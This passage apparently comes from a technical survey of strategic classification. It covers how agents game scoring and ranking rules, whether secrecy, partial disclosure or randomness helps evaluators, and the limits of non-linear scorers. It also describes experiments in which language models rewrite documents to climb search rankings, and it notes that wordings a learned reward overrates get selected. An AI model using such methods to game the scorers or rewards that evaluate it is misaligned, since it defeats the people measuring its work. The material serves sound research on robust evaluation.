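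Being accurate on average takes far fewer queries, but computing time becomes the obstacle. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that beyond a certain fixed depth no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network even approximately, however freely it chooses its queries. An efficient method exists for networks with a single hidden layer.

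These are worst-case results, so a particular trained ranker might be easier to copy. Cryptographers have developed practical methods for recovering network parameters, but these methods have limits. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) notes that access to numerical outputs doesn't reduce the task to ordinary linear regression, and its experiments rely on inside information about the target network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) considers attackers who see only category labels. It found that some units almost never switch off, so exposing them can take a number of queries exponential in the network's depth, and it proposes a way around this problem.

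An agent can raise its score without a copy of the scorer by making a small change to its submission, keeping the change if the score rises, and trying another. If the scorer returns numbers, the agent can nudge each of $d$ features in turn, which takes $d+1$ queries including the starting point, and then move in whichever direction raises the score fastest. This local search ends when no small change helps. The result may be far below the highest possible score, but it is no lower than where the agent started. Nelson (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, proved a stronger result for a simpler family of classifiers. There, an agent can find an accepted submission that is nearly as close as possible to the one it wants, without mapping the whole boundary between accepted and rejected submissions.

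Local search is harder for a web publisher, who sees only how pages rank and not their scores. If an edit raises a page's score but doesn't move it past a rival, the publisher can't tell that it helped. The top-ranked page has already scored higher, which is one reason to copy it even if the ranker's scoring function has many local maxima.

### Language models as publishers

Several experiments have had language models do the rewriting with only the information a real publisher sees. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the documents and rankings from earlier rounds and asked it to edit a document so that it would rank higher. They first inserted its edits into past student competitions. Their main measure was the share of possible places a document gained. With E5, a neural ranker that compares numerical representations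 of the query and document, edits from the better of their two main prompts gained 34%.

The students in those old competitions couldn't respond to the model's edits. In live competitions against students who didn't know they were facing a bot, the same prompt gained 5%, while the students lost about 1%. The other main prompt gained 10%, while the students gained 3%. The bots' advantage was much smaller in live play, although the live competitions also used different queries. Human judges found 80% of the bots' documents relevant, compared with about 65% of the students', so the bots weren't gaining places by sacrificing relevance.

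Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, replaced the students with language models. In their simulator, four or five copies of a small model, each with a different persona, compete for 30 rounds. The models imitated winners even more than students did, and their documents were less varied. In competitions between copies of Google's Gemma 2, only about half of the documents were still distinct by the end. When told not to copy, Meta's Llama 3.1 produced more distinct documents, but judges rated the top-ranked ones slightly lower for quality and relevance in most rounds.

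Changing the ranker barely affected these patterns. Changing the language model had the largest effect, followed by changing the prompt. This suggests that the models mostly showed a general tendency to imitate and learned little about the particular ranker they faced. Some of the similarity must also come from copies of one model competing with each other. Among the 84 students, those who could use AI tools wrote documents less like the previous round's than those who couldn't.

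A model can also learn from rankings through training. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) trained language models as publishers on a ranker's preferences. Each training example paired the document the ranker put first with the one it put last, and training made the model more likely to write documents like the first. The model had no access to scores or the ranker's internals.

The researchers collected these pairs in two ways. In the static version, the model wrote several variants of a document for each of 450 queries, and the ranker ordered them. In the dynamic version, five untrained agents competed for each query over 30 rounds, so the examples also showed how rivals' documents changed. The table gives the share of rounds that Mistral's small model won on 50 new queries, with the prompt that worked best. An agent with no advantage would win 20%.

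| Training examples | Against different language models | Against untrained copies of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 29% | 58% |
| Dynamic | 60% | 75% |

Mordo and colleagues conclude that a publisher has to learn both the ranker and how to compete with rivals who adapt. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to compete. As they describe the two procedures, the static one yields one pair per query and the dynamic one yields a pair in each of 30 rounds, so the extra data may account for part of the difference. The benefit of dynamic training also varied between models. Against other language models, Llama won only 24% of rounds after dynamic training, the same as its best untrained rival.

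The training carried over to rankers that the agent had not trained on, but unevenly. After training on E5, the Mistral agent won 27% to 29% of rounds under three other rankers. After training on Contriever, another neural ranker, it won 44% to 58%, with its best result under BM25, an older word-matching formula that works quite differently from Contriever. The agent had apparently learned to write documents that many rankers score highly, so a publisher may be able to practice on a public ranker before competing under a secret one. But in the simulations in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), publishers were less able to gain rank when the queries came from a different type of system than the ranker.

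The trained agents partly learned to write better documents. In the first round, judges found their documents significantly more relevant than the untrained agents' documents, and the trained agents won more often. By round 30 the advantage had shrunk, because the untrained agents had improved as everyone's documents became more alike.

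## Does keeping the scorer secret help the evaluator?

Agents can learn a good deal about a scorer they can't see, but usually not everything. Their remaining uncertainty may not protect the evaluator from gaming, because the evaluator doesn't know what agents believe about the rule and so can't predict how they will respond.

Ghalme and colleagues studied an evaluator who has already adjusted its rule to allow for gaming, and who then chooses whether to publish it. The price of opacity is the increase in the evaluator's error rate when agents have to estimate a secret rule from other people's results:

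$$\text{price of opacity}=\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f)$$

Here $f$ is the scorer and $\hat f$ is the agents' estimate of it. The first term is the share of people the scorer misclassifies when they respond to the estimate, and the second is the share it misclassifies when they respond to the scorer itself. If the first term is larger, the evaluator should publish the scorer.

### How a small misunderstanding becomes a large error

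In the pass-mark example, abilities are spread evenly from −5 to 5, people at 0 or above are qualified, and anyone will raise their score by up to 2 points to pass. An evaluator who publishes a pass mark of 2 judges everybody correctly.

Suppose the evaluator hides the passing mark of 2 and people believe it is 1.9. Qualified people with abilities below 1.9 raise their scores to exactly 1.9 and fail. Those with abilities between 1.9 and 2 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and fail too. The evaluator wrongly rejects 20% of the population, although only 1% of people had original scores between 1.9 and 2.

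If people believe the mark is 2.1, nearly all qualified people aim a little too high and pass. Only those between 0 and 0.1 give up, because they think they can't reach it.

| Mark people believe in | Original scores on which the two marks disagree | People misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1% | 20% |
| 1.99 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.01 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2.1 | 1% | 1% |

Ghalme and colleagues define the disagreement set as the submissions for which the real rule and the estimate give different verdicts. The enlargement set contains everyone whose final verdict depends on which of the two they respond to. It can be much larger than the disagreement set because best responders stop exactly where they expect to pass, so a tiny error about that point affects everyone who moved there.

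Everyone in the enlargement set would pass under the published rule and fails under the secret one. The reverse can't happen, because anyone who finds an affordable passing submission by guessing could also have found it by reading the rule. Let $a$ be the share of the population who are qualified and fail because of secrecy, and $b$ the share who are unqualified and fail because of it. The enlargement set then has size $a+b$, and the price of opacity is $a-b$. The unqualified people in $b$ were all errors under the published rule, so $b$ can't exceed $\text{err}(f,f)$. Therefore

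$$a-b=(a+b)-2b\;\ge\;(a+b)-2\,\text{err}(f,f)$$

Keeping the rule secret increases the evaluator's error whenever the enlargement set's share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate. In the example, the published rule makes no errors, so secrecy accounts for the whole 20% error.

Secrecy can still help if the published rule would let in many unqualified people. Suppose the evaluator sets the mark at 0, which wrongly passes 20% of people when everyone knows the mark. If the evaluator hides it and people believe it is −0.1, the unqualified people who game all stop at −0.1 and fail, and the evaluator makes no mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues also found that hiding the rule reduced errors in a simulation where abilities came from two overlapping bell curves, and it continued to do so as agents saw more data. But an evaluator who raises the mark to allow for gaming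 and then hides it is likely to reject the qualified people the higher mark was meant to identify.

### Simulated applicants in the dark

To measure the errors caused by secrecy, Ghalme and colleagues simulated people whose abilities followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As in the pass-mark example, people at 0 or above were qualified and could move up to 2 points. Each person estimated the rule from a separate random sample of earlier cases. When the samples had only a few cases, secrecy caused the evaluator to misjudge about half the population. That share fell to about 30% by 100 cases and then levelled off, even though people's estimates had become very accurate.

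This could be because only low guesses add to the price. About 48% of such a population lies between 0 and 2. If all of them guessed low, the price would be about 0.48, and if half did, it would be about 0.24. More data makes the errors smaller, but about half of the guesses can still be too low. In a related simulation with a single feature, the price was about 0.35 in roughly half of the runs and 0 in the others.

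The researchers then used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, with the site's own risk grades as the correct answers. They simulated how applicants would change six features, such as available credit and bank card use. When applicants knew the rule, the algorithm from Hardt and colleagues was about as accurate as a standard classifier when nobody games (84%). Secrecy lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096.

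When applicants had 128 earlier decisions to learn from, some changed their features in seemingly arbitrary directions. With 1,024, most changed them in the right direction, but many didn't change them enough to reach the boundary. When applicants had little information, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy people it would have approved if published. Overall accuracy fell by less because secrecy also kept out uncreditworthy applicants.

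Secrecy also favored people with useful contacts. In another version, applicants learned only from the results of friends and friends of friends in Prosper's social network. One borrower would have received a loan without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had failed to get one, so she misjudged the rule, altered her application and was rejected.

Applicants can protect themselves by aiming a little higher than their estimate. In the pass-mark example, when people believe the mark is 1.9, a margin of 0.1 reduces the error from 20% to 1%. The remaining 1% are people who think they have already passed. The loan applicants needed much more help because they could also be wrong about which features to change. To close most of the gap, each applicant needed about 1,000 earlier decisions and a margin equal to 10% of the most they were willing to spend.

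An evaluator who knew what people believed could adjust the rule instead. If everyone thinks the mark is 1.9, setting it at 1.9 leaves only a 1% error. Ghalme and colleagues proved that an evaluator who can predict people's estimates can learn a good rule from data in the usual way, but they consider that ability unrealistic.

### What one trial submission changes

These applicants could only observe other people's results. Suppose instead that everyone in the pass-mark example can make one free trial submission to the real scorer. Each person tries the highest score they can reach, which is their ability plus 2. The scorer accepts the trial from everyone with an ability of 0 or more, and they can then submit the same score for real. It rejects the trial from everyone below 0, and they leave their scores unchanged.

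This one query reduces the error from 20% to zero, although nobody has learned the mark. Some people will spend more than they need to, but a few further queries would fix that. This is an inference from the example, and Ghalme and colleagues didn't test agents who can query the scorer.

A trial submission also removes any benefit of secrecy. If the evaluator leaves the mark at 0 and relies on people to guess too low, everyone at −2 or above can learn from one trial each that they can pass, and the error returns to 20%. In this example, a secret scorer that people can query gives the same verdicts as a published one. Findings about agents who only observe therefore may not hold for agents who can query. With many features, one trial won't be enough, and the number needed depends on the kind of scorer.

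*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows that an evaluator can't choose which queries to refuse in a way that works against every agent. Refusing to judge borderline submissions stops agents who know the rule from confirming that they have just passed, but it reveals to agents who don't know the rule that they are close to the boundary.

### Secrecy when the rule changes

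An evaluator who updates its rule might expect secrecy to keep it ahead of the agents it judges. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an evaluator who judges people one at a time and learns from its mistakes. Agents don't see the current rule, but they know the earlier ones, as applicants do when universities publish past cutoffs. They respond to a weighted average of the old rules, in which each rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one that replaced it.

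Hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Even after the evaluator finds a perfect rule, it keeps misjudging people because they keep responding to its old rules until the influence of those rules fades.

Secrecy also makes mistakes less informative. Suppose three types of applicant can all make themselves look like a fourth type. Only one of the three is qualified, but the evaluator doesn't know which and currently rejects everybody. If the rule is public, a qualified applicant sees that no change will help and applies honestly, so the evaluator learns from the mistake which type is qualified. If the rule is secret, the applicant may imitate the fourth type, and the evaluator can't tell which of the three they are. Shao and colleagues proved that secrecy can multiply the number of mistakes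 by the largest number of types that can make themselves look the same.

These results assume the worst case, where an adversary chooses the order people arrive in and how they decide between equally attractive options. An ordinary evaluator may therefore lose much less by hiding its rule.

### Telling agents part of the rule

An evaluator can also give true but partial information about its rule. For example, a company might tell job candidates which topics an interview will cover. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this as announcing a set of possible rules that must include the real one. Agents start with shared beliefs about how likely each rule is, drop the rules outside the announced set, and choose the submission with the best expected payoff.

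In one example, people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those who start at 1.9 or above are qualified. Passing is worth the effort of adding up to one point. A pass mark of 2.9 would offset this gaming, but the scale stops at 2. With a published mark of 2, everyone who starts above 1 passes, and only 55% of verdicts are correct.

Now suppose people think there is a 90% chance that the mark is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, while the real mark is still 2. Raising a score from 1.8 to 2 takes effort worth 0.2 but improves the perceived chance of passing by only 10 percentage points. Only people who score above 1.9 find it worthwhile to raise their score to 2, so every verdict is correct.

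This depends on people being badly wrong about the mark. The 45% of the population between 0.9 and 1.8 all raise their scores to 1.8 and gain nothing, and they would discover their mistake with a single trial submission at 1.8. The evaluator also doesn't need to announce anything, because people already consider only these two marks.

Partial disclosure can work better than either silence or full disclosure. In the earlier pass-mark example, where passing is worth 2, suppose the evaluator cannot change the mark from 1. Publishing it lets in unqualified people between −1 and 0, a 10% error. If the evaluator says nothing and people think the mark is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, an extra point isn't worth the effort. Nobody raises their score, and qualified people between 0 and 1 fail, which is also a 10% error. But if the evaluator announces that the mark is between 1 and 2, qualified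 people below 2 raise their scores to 2 to be safe, while the effort is too great for unqualified people, so there are no errors.

The evaluator could have got the same result by publishing a mark of 2, so the vague announcement helps only if the evaluator can't raise the mark. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* reaches a similar conclusion for very cautious agents, who change their submissions only if they are sure the new version will pass. For them, an uncertain pass mark has the same effect as a different manipulation cost, and it can't make the rule more accurate than the rule would be if nobody gamed it.

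An evaluator can deter more gaming by announcing several possible formulas without saying which it will use. Suppose a company says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but not which. A cautious candidate who is good at only one has to learn the other, and may decide it isn't worth the effort. The company can therefore discourage candidates who could have prepared for a single known topic, even though it tests only one.

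In a simulation, a published rule that accounted for gaming was 88.4% accurate. Announcing two possible rules raised this to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. The researchers built the data from three linear rules, so it suited the method unusually well. They also tried announcing a range for each weight in a formula that predicts employment from real American data, again with simulated responses. Accuracy rose as the ranges widened, then levelled off. When they trained a rule for full disclosure and made its weights vague afterwards, accuracy quickly fell to about 50%.

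The method needs a limit on what the evaluator may announce. Without one, the evaluator could announce both the real rule and its exact opposite. No submission passes both, so cautious agents would do nothing. The model doesn't allow for less cautious agents, who might prepare for one topic and hope it is the right one.

Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best announcement is NP-hard when agents' beliefs can take any form, even if the rule is just a pass mark. It becomes easy when agents think every mark on a list is equally likely. They also proved that full disclosure always leads to the fewest wrongful rejections, and that saying nothing never leads to more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure. A lender who mainly fears bad loans therefore has more reason to say nothing than an aid agency that mainly wants to avoid turning away people in need.

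### Adding randomness

An evaluator can publish its rule and still discourage gaming by making the outcome partly random. Random ranking can give publishers a reason to write more varied pages, and random acceptance reduces what people gain from a higher score.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example with two possible scores. Half the people score 1 and are unqualified, and half score 2 and are qualified. Passing has a benefit of 1, and moving from 1 to 2 takes effort equivalent to 0.5. Any fixed rule gets half the verdicts wrong, because the unqualified people can copy the qualified ones and there is no higher score to demand. If the evaluator instead accepts everyone who scores 2 and a random half of those who score 1, moving up improves the chance of passing by 50 percentage points. That gain only equals the effort,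 so nobody moves, and accuracy rises to 75%.

They also measure a rule's efficiency, which is its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on changing their submissions. For a broad class of costs, they prove that some randomised rule achieves the highest possible efficiency while giving nobody a reason to change their submission.

In the pass-mark example, such a rule rejects everyone below −1 and accepts everyone above 1. Between these points, the chance of acceptance rises by 50 percentage points per point of ability. The effort of gaining an extra point then exactly equals the benefit, so nobody makes the effort, but the rule misjudges 5% of people on average. A fixed mark of 2 makes no mistakes, but qualified people between 0 and 2 have to raise their scores by an average of 1 point each. If passing is worth 1, the randomised rule has an efficiency of 0.95 and the fixed mark 0.9. An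 evaluator who cares only about accuracy would still choose the fixed mark.

Randomised rules are hard to maintain. Once nobody is gaming, the evaluator can see people's true abilities and would do better with an ordinary cutoff at 0. If people expect the evaluator to switch, they will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg proved that whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than the best fixed one, the evaluator is tempted to abandon it in this way. The law may also require the same decision for identical applicants. And if people can apply repeatedly, with a fresh random draw each time, someone with a 50% chance of passing has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

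They suggest using a noisier measurement instead. In the example with two scores, suppose the test gives unqualified people a reading of 2 half the time. The evaluator accepts only readings of 2 and again gets 75% of verdicts right. It has no reason to change the rule afterwards, because it never sees the true scores. Noise can also make the rule fairer. In another example, two groups are equally qualified but face different manipulation costs, and the most accurate fixed rule works less well for the smaller group. Enough noise stops both groups from gaming, makes the rule equally accurate for them, and sometimes improves overall accuracy.

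Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, proved that the best randomised rule is at least as accurate as the best fixed one, since a fixed rule is just a randomised rule with every probability set to 0 or 1. More usefully, they showed that the error from learning with limited data shrinks at the same rate for randomised rules as for fixed ones.

Noise in what people are told about the scoring rule has different effects from noise in the decision. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) considers two groups that see a noisy version of a scoring formula, one of which can change its features more easily. If people take the noisy formula at face value, they put effort into features that hardly matter. The group that can change more easily makes larger changes, so it wastes more effort.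 With true weights of 1 and 0.5 and the paper's illustrative values for how hard it is for each group to change, this group loses its net advantage when the noise reaches a standard deviation of about 0.67, and does worse than the other group beyond that. If people instead combine the noisy formula sensibly with what they already believed, the gap between the groups stays limited and is often smallest when the evaluator reveals an intermediate amount of information.

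## What changes when the scorer is a non-linear learned model?

Raising the pass mark to offset gaming works when the boundary between accepted and rejected submissions is simple, the evaluator knows how much effort people need to change their submissions' features, and people can work out the easiest way to pass. A linear scorer with many features can meet these conditions. If effort is measured by the straight-line distance between the original and changed features, everyone who games the scorer changes their features in the same direction, and the evaluator can offset this by shifting the whole boundary.

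A neural network's decision boundary can curve, so people with different features move in different directions. This makes each of the three conditions harder to meet.

### Gaming expands whatever the evaluator accepts

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, study agents who can move up to a distance $\alpha$ in any direction. An agent is accepted if it starts within $\alpha$ of any point the classifier accepts, so the starting points that lead to acceptance form the original accepted region expanded by $\alpha$ on every side.

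Suppose that agents on a line can move up to 2 units, and the evaluator wants to accept only those who start between 0 and 1. This is impossible, because any rule that accepts anything lets in everyone from an interval at least 4 units wide. Even if the evaluator accepts only submissions at exactly 0.5, everyone who starts between −1.5 and 2.5 can move there. It can, however, accept exactly the agents who start between 0 and 6 by publishing a rule that accepts only submissions from 2 to 4, which is like raising the pass mark, but from both sides.

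The range of people an evaluator rejects can be arbitrarily narrow. If each person can move by at most 2 in either direction, the evaluator can reject only the people between 0 and 1 by rejecting every submission between −2 and 3. Anyone at 0 or below can submit −2 or lower, anyone at 1 or above can submit 3 or higher, and the people in between can do neither.

With two or more features, the expansion also smooths the boundary. An accepted disc of radius $r$ grows to radius $r+\alpha$. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius, so a boundary with curvature $\kappa$ ends up with

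$$\kappa_\Delta=\frac{\kappa}{1+\alpha\kappa}$$

After gaming, the accepted region's outward curvature can't exceed $1/\alpha$, however sharply the region bulged before. Gaming rounds off outward corners, including those where the flat pieces of a ReLU network's boundary meet. Accepted regions below a certain size or width can't exist after gaming.

Neural networks are universal approximators: a large enough one can approximate practically any rule as closely as desired. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that neural networks lose this property when agents respond. The agents' movement causes this limit, which applies to every kind of model. Linear scorers lose nothing, but only because they could never pick out a small region anyway.

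### How much accuracy does the evaluator lose?

Suppose people stand at the whole numbers on a line, with qualified people at even numbers and unqualified people at odd ones. If nobody moves, a rule that alternates between accepting and rejecting along the line can judge everyone correctly. If people can move up to 2 units, the best rule accepts only those who end up at 2, 8, 14 and so on. Accepting 2 lets in everyone who started from 0 to 4, of whom three are qualified and two aren't, and the rule correctly rejects the person at 5. The pattern repeats, so the rule judges four of every six people correctly, or 67%.

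Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld proved that accuracy in this arrangement can't exceed

$$0.5+\frac{1}{\lfloor 2\alpha+1\rfloor}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The limit is 70% when people can move 2 units, and it approaches 50% as they move farther. They also constructed populations in which no rule does better than giving everybody the more common verdict. Each qualified person in these populations has unqualified people very close by on all sides, so at least one of them can reach any submission that the qualified person can.

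These arrangements are deliberately awkward. In an experiment with random data, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld drew 25 qualified and 25 unqualified people from two bell-shaped clouds and calculated the highest accuracy that any rule could reach. That accuracy is always 100% without gaming, but with gaming it fell as the clouds got closer together and as people became able to move farther. When the clouds were close, it was still well above the accuracy of the best straight line, so a non-linear scorer kept much of its advantage.

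The 100% benchmark overstates how much useful accuracy is lost, though. When the clouds overlap, a rule can get all 50 people right only by memorising their positions, which wouldn't help it judge new people. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld suggest that gaming might even prevent some overfitting.

Gaming can make the boundary simpler or more complex, depending on how far agents move. In an experiment with random polynomial rules of degree 1 to 10, short moves had little effect on the degree needed to describe the boundary after gaming. Longer moves created sharp kinks where parts of the expanded region met, so the result needed a higher degree than the original rule. With the longest moves, the most complicated rules became simpler because the expanded region had covered much of their original boundary.

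### Can the evaluator still learn a good rule?

The amount of data an evaluator needs depends on the VC dimension of the rules it chooses from. The VC dimension is the largest number of people to whom those rules can give every possible combination of verdicts. If it is infinite, no amount of data guarantees a good rule.

Gaming can reduce the VC dimension of a class of rules from infinity to zero. For example, suppose each rule rejects tiny discs around some set of grid points and accepts everything else. The rules can produce any combination of accept and reject decisions for people at the grid points, but once people can move out of the discs, every rule accepts everyone. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld proved that gaming can't lower the VC dimension if it is finite and rescaling the inputs of any rule gives another rule in the class, as it does for most kinds of neural network. They also conjectured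 that gaming never makes a learnable class unlearnable.

Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) disproved this in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*. In a simplified version of their counterexample, each rule has its own set of whole numbers from 1 to $n$ and accepts one point just above each number in the set. The tiny offset is different for every rule, so no two rules accept the same point and the VC dimension is 1. If people can move a third of a unit, someone at 1⅓ can reach an accepted point just above 1 but not one just above 2, so the offsets no longer matter. The rules can then produce any combination of acceptances and rejections for people at 1⅓, 2⅓ and so on, and the VC dimension rises to $n$. In the full version, it becomes infinite for every distance people can move.

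Practical scorers don't encode information in decimal places like this. Filmus and colleagues proved that a class remains learnable if formulas using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both its rules and the agents' costs. This covers neural networks with common activation functions. However, the amount of data needed for their guarantee grows with the number of parameters, so the guarantee is of little practical use for a network with billions of them.

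Finding the rule can also be computationally hard. In the original Jury and Contestant game, finding a nearly optimal rule was already NP-hard with distance-based costs. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that even the weaker goal of finding a rule that can't be improved by changing any single verdict is PLS-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of local search problems with no known fast solution.

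### What if the evaluator has the cost wrong?

In the pass-mark example, a small mistake about how far people can move makes the evaluator misjudge only a few people whose ability is close to 0.

With several features the harm can be much greater, even for a linear scorer. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) consider two cost functions that weigh the features even slightly differently. They prove that, for any such pair, some population has a perfect rule under each cost function, but a perfect rule for one misclassifies half the population under the other.

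They also analysed a more natural population, in which qualified and unqualified people form two equal bell-shaped distributions. If the centres are four standard deviations apart, the best rule is 97.7% accurate. By their formula, an evaluator who misjudges how far people will move by one standard deviation is 92% accurate, and one who misjudges it by two is 75% accurate. With many features, small errors about how hard each one is to change can add up to a mistake this large. Errors about the features that are easiest to change reduce accuracy the most.

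Overestimating how far people can move isn't safe either, because it leads to wrongful rejections. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead choose the rule that does best in the worst case over a range of plausible costs. Their method is fast because, for a linear scorer, the cost matters only in setting the most that gaming can add to a score. Under a neural scorer, this maximum varies between submissions, so the method doesn't carry over directly.

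### Why best responses are hard to compute

An agent can find its best response to a linear scorer with one formula. If the scorer is a neural network, the agent has to search for the nearest accepted submission, even if it knows every parameter. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that, for ReLU networks, just deciding whether any change within a given distance alters the verdict is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a closely related problem, deciding whether some valid input produces a given kind of output, is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

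Even approximating the smallest change that flips the verdict is hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always estimate the size of this change to within a factor of about $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of units in the network. They measured size as the sum of the changes to each feature. They also report that an exact method can take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden units.

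None of this protects the evaluator much. An agent needs only one workable change, and attackers have found such changes for image classifiers, malware detectors and many other systems. The agent can also test a candidate change by running the scorer once. An evaluator who wants to prove that a particular person can't game the scorer has to rule out every change that person could make.

The evaluator also needs to predict how agents will respond to train a scorer that allows for those responses. One way to simplify this is to assume that agents treat the scorer as linear around their own submission, as Xie and colleagues do in their theoretical model. This works best when agents change their submissions only slightly.

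A common alternative replaces the yes/no verdict with the underlying score $h$ and has agents maximise $h(z)-c(x,z)$, where $x$ is the original submission and $z$ the changed one. Suppose the score is $h(z)=z$, the pass mark is 0, passing is worth 2 and the cost is $(z-x)^2/2$. It is worth moving up to 2 units to pass, but agents who maximise $h(z)-c(x,z)$ always move exactly 1. Someone at −0.5 goes to 0.5, although 0 would have been enough. Someone at −1.5 goes to −0.5 and fails, although moving the 1.5 units needed to pass would have been worthwhile.

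Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, return to what the agent actually wants, which is to pass at the lowest cost. They minimise $c(x,z)$ on the conditions that $h(z)\ge 0$ and $c(x,z)<2$. To handle the conditions, they use the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal L=c(x,z)-\lambda\,(h(z)-\epsilon)+\mu\,(c(x,z)-2)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are penalties that can't be negative. The algorithm alternates between adjusting $z$ to lower $\mathcal L$ and adjusting the penalties to raise it. While the submission fails, $\lambda$ grows and pushes it towards acceptance. Once it passes with room to spare, $\lambda$ shrinks and the cost pulls it back towards the boundary. If the final submission fails or costs too much, the agent keeps the original.

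The algorithm may stop at a local optimum, a submission that no small change improves. Geary and colleagues say that it is sure to find the best response if the score $h$ and the cost are both convex, but this guarantee requires a concave score and a convex cost. For example, the convex score $h(z)=z^2-1$ accepts everything below −1 and above 1, so an agent at 0.2 has a local optimum on each side, and only the one at 1 is the best response.

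On a dataset of loan applicants, an ordinary neural network was 73.6% accurate without gaming and 50.0% accurate when simulated applicants gamed it with the Lagrangian method. Training the network against this gaming raised its accuracy under gaming to 54.3% but reduced its accuracy without gaming to 62.5%.

### Training against better predictions

Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, tested the method on nine datasets and compared two ways of using it in training. As with the Nash and Stackelberg lenders, Nash-style training treats the agents' current responses as fixed, while Stackelberg-style training accounts for how those responses will change as the network changes. All figures in the table are percentages for neural networks, and accuracy is measured after gaming.

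| Dataset | Gamed, gradient method | Gamed, Lagrangian method | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Nash-style | Accuracy, Stackelberg-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 0.4 | 12.8 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Credit card default | 1.7 | 4.7 | 81.6 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Employee | 17.3 | 15.6 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 5.0 | 20.9 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 1.3 | 9.5 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
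| HR analytics | 4.4 | 13.3 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile c36 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 62.2 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 1.5 | 25.5 | 71.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water quality | 0.7 | 12.8 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

The Lagrangian method found more successful manipulations on eight of the nine datasets. Each one is genuine, because the method discards any that fail or cost too much. The method that finds more is therefore closer to the true best response, but we can't tell from the count how many it missed.

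The Lagrangian method may have missed many successful manipulations. Geary and colleagues set the costs so that about half of the points in each dataset could game a linear classifier, but in their tests on linear models the method found successful manipulations for only 0.3% to 38% of points. The accuracy figures describe agents who search about as well as the two search methods do, and better searchers could produce different results.

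Stackelberg-style training was best or joint best on seven datasets, but its average gain over ordinary training was only about 2 percentage points. Nash-style training beat Stackelberg-style training by more than 21 points on the mobile dataset, which gave it the higher overall average. Anticipating how agents will adjust seems to help in most cases, but these results don't show that it is clearly the best method.

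### What is different about text?

The experiments above treat a submission as a list of numbers and the manipulation cost as a distance, which doesn't fit web pages and chatbot answers well. A neural scorer may convert a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance between embeddings could then serve as the manipulation cost. The game between publishers with a target document used a similar measure.

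But embedding distance has little to do with what a change costs a publisher. A language model can reword a whole page in seconds for almost nothing. Adding one correct figure from a new laboratory test changes only a few characters but might take months. Distance is also the same in both directions, whereas deleting a well-researched section is much easier than writing it. An evaluator who uses embedding distance may therefore badly misjudge the cost, which can be harmful even when the scorer is linear.

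The expansion argument still works with a more realistic cost. If rewording is free, a publisher can present its content $k$ in any wording $w$, so the content effectively receives its best score over all wordings:

$$S(k)=\max_w s(k,w)$$

Suppose two pages give the same medical advice, and the scorer rates a confident wording at 0.9 and a cautious one at 0.6. Both publishers can use the confident wording and get 0.9, so confidence is no longer informative. The scorer has to rely on things that are hard to fake, such as facts it can check elsewhere. Publishers who choose the highest-scoring wording also tend to choose wordings that the scorer overrates, and this problem is more serious when a model is trained against a learned reward.

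No publisher can try every wording, so the score it gets depends on how well it searches. Suppose small edits can raise a page's score from 0.4 to 0.6, after which every further small edit lowers it, while a complete rewrite would score 0.9. A publisher who makes only small edits stops at 0.6. This couldn't happen if the ranker had a single peak, but a neural ranker may have several. If the evaluator accepts only pages that score at least 0.8, this publisher won't get in until it has a better writing tool. Gaming can therefore increase even if the scorer and the price of rewriting stay the same.

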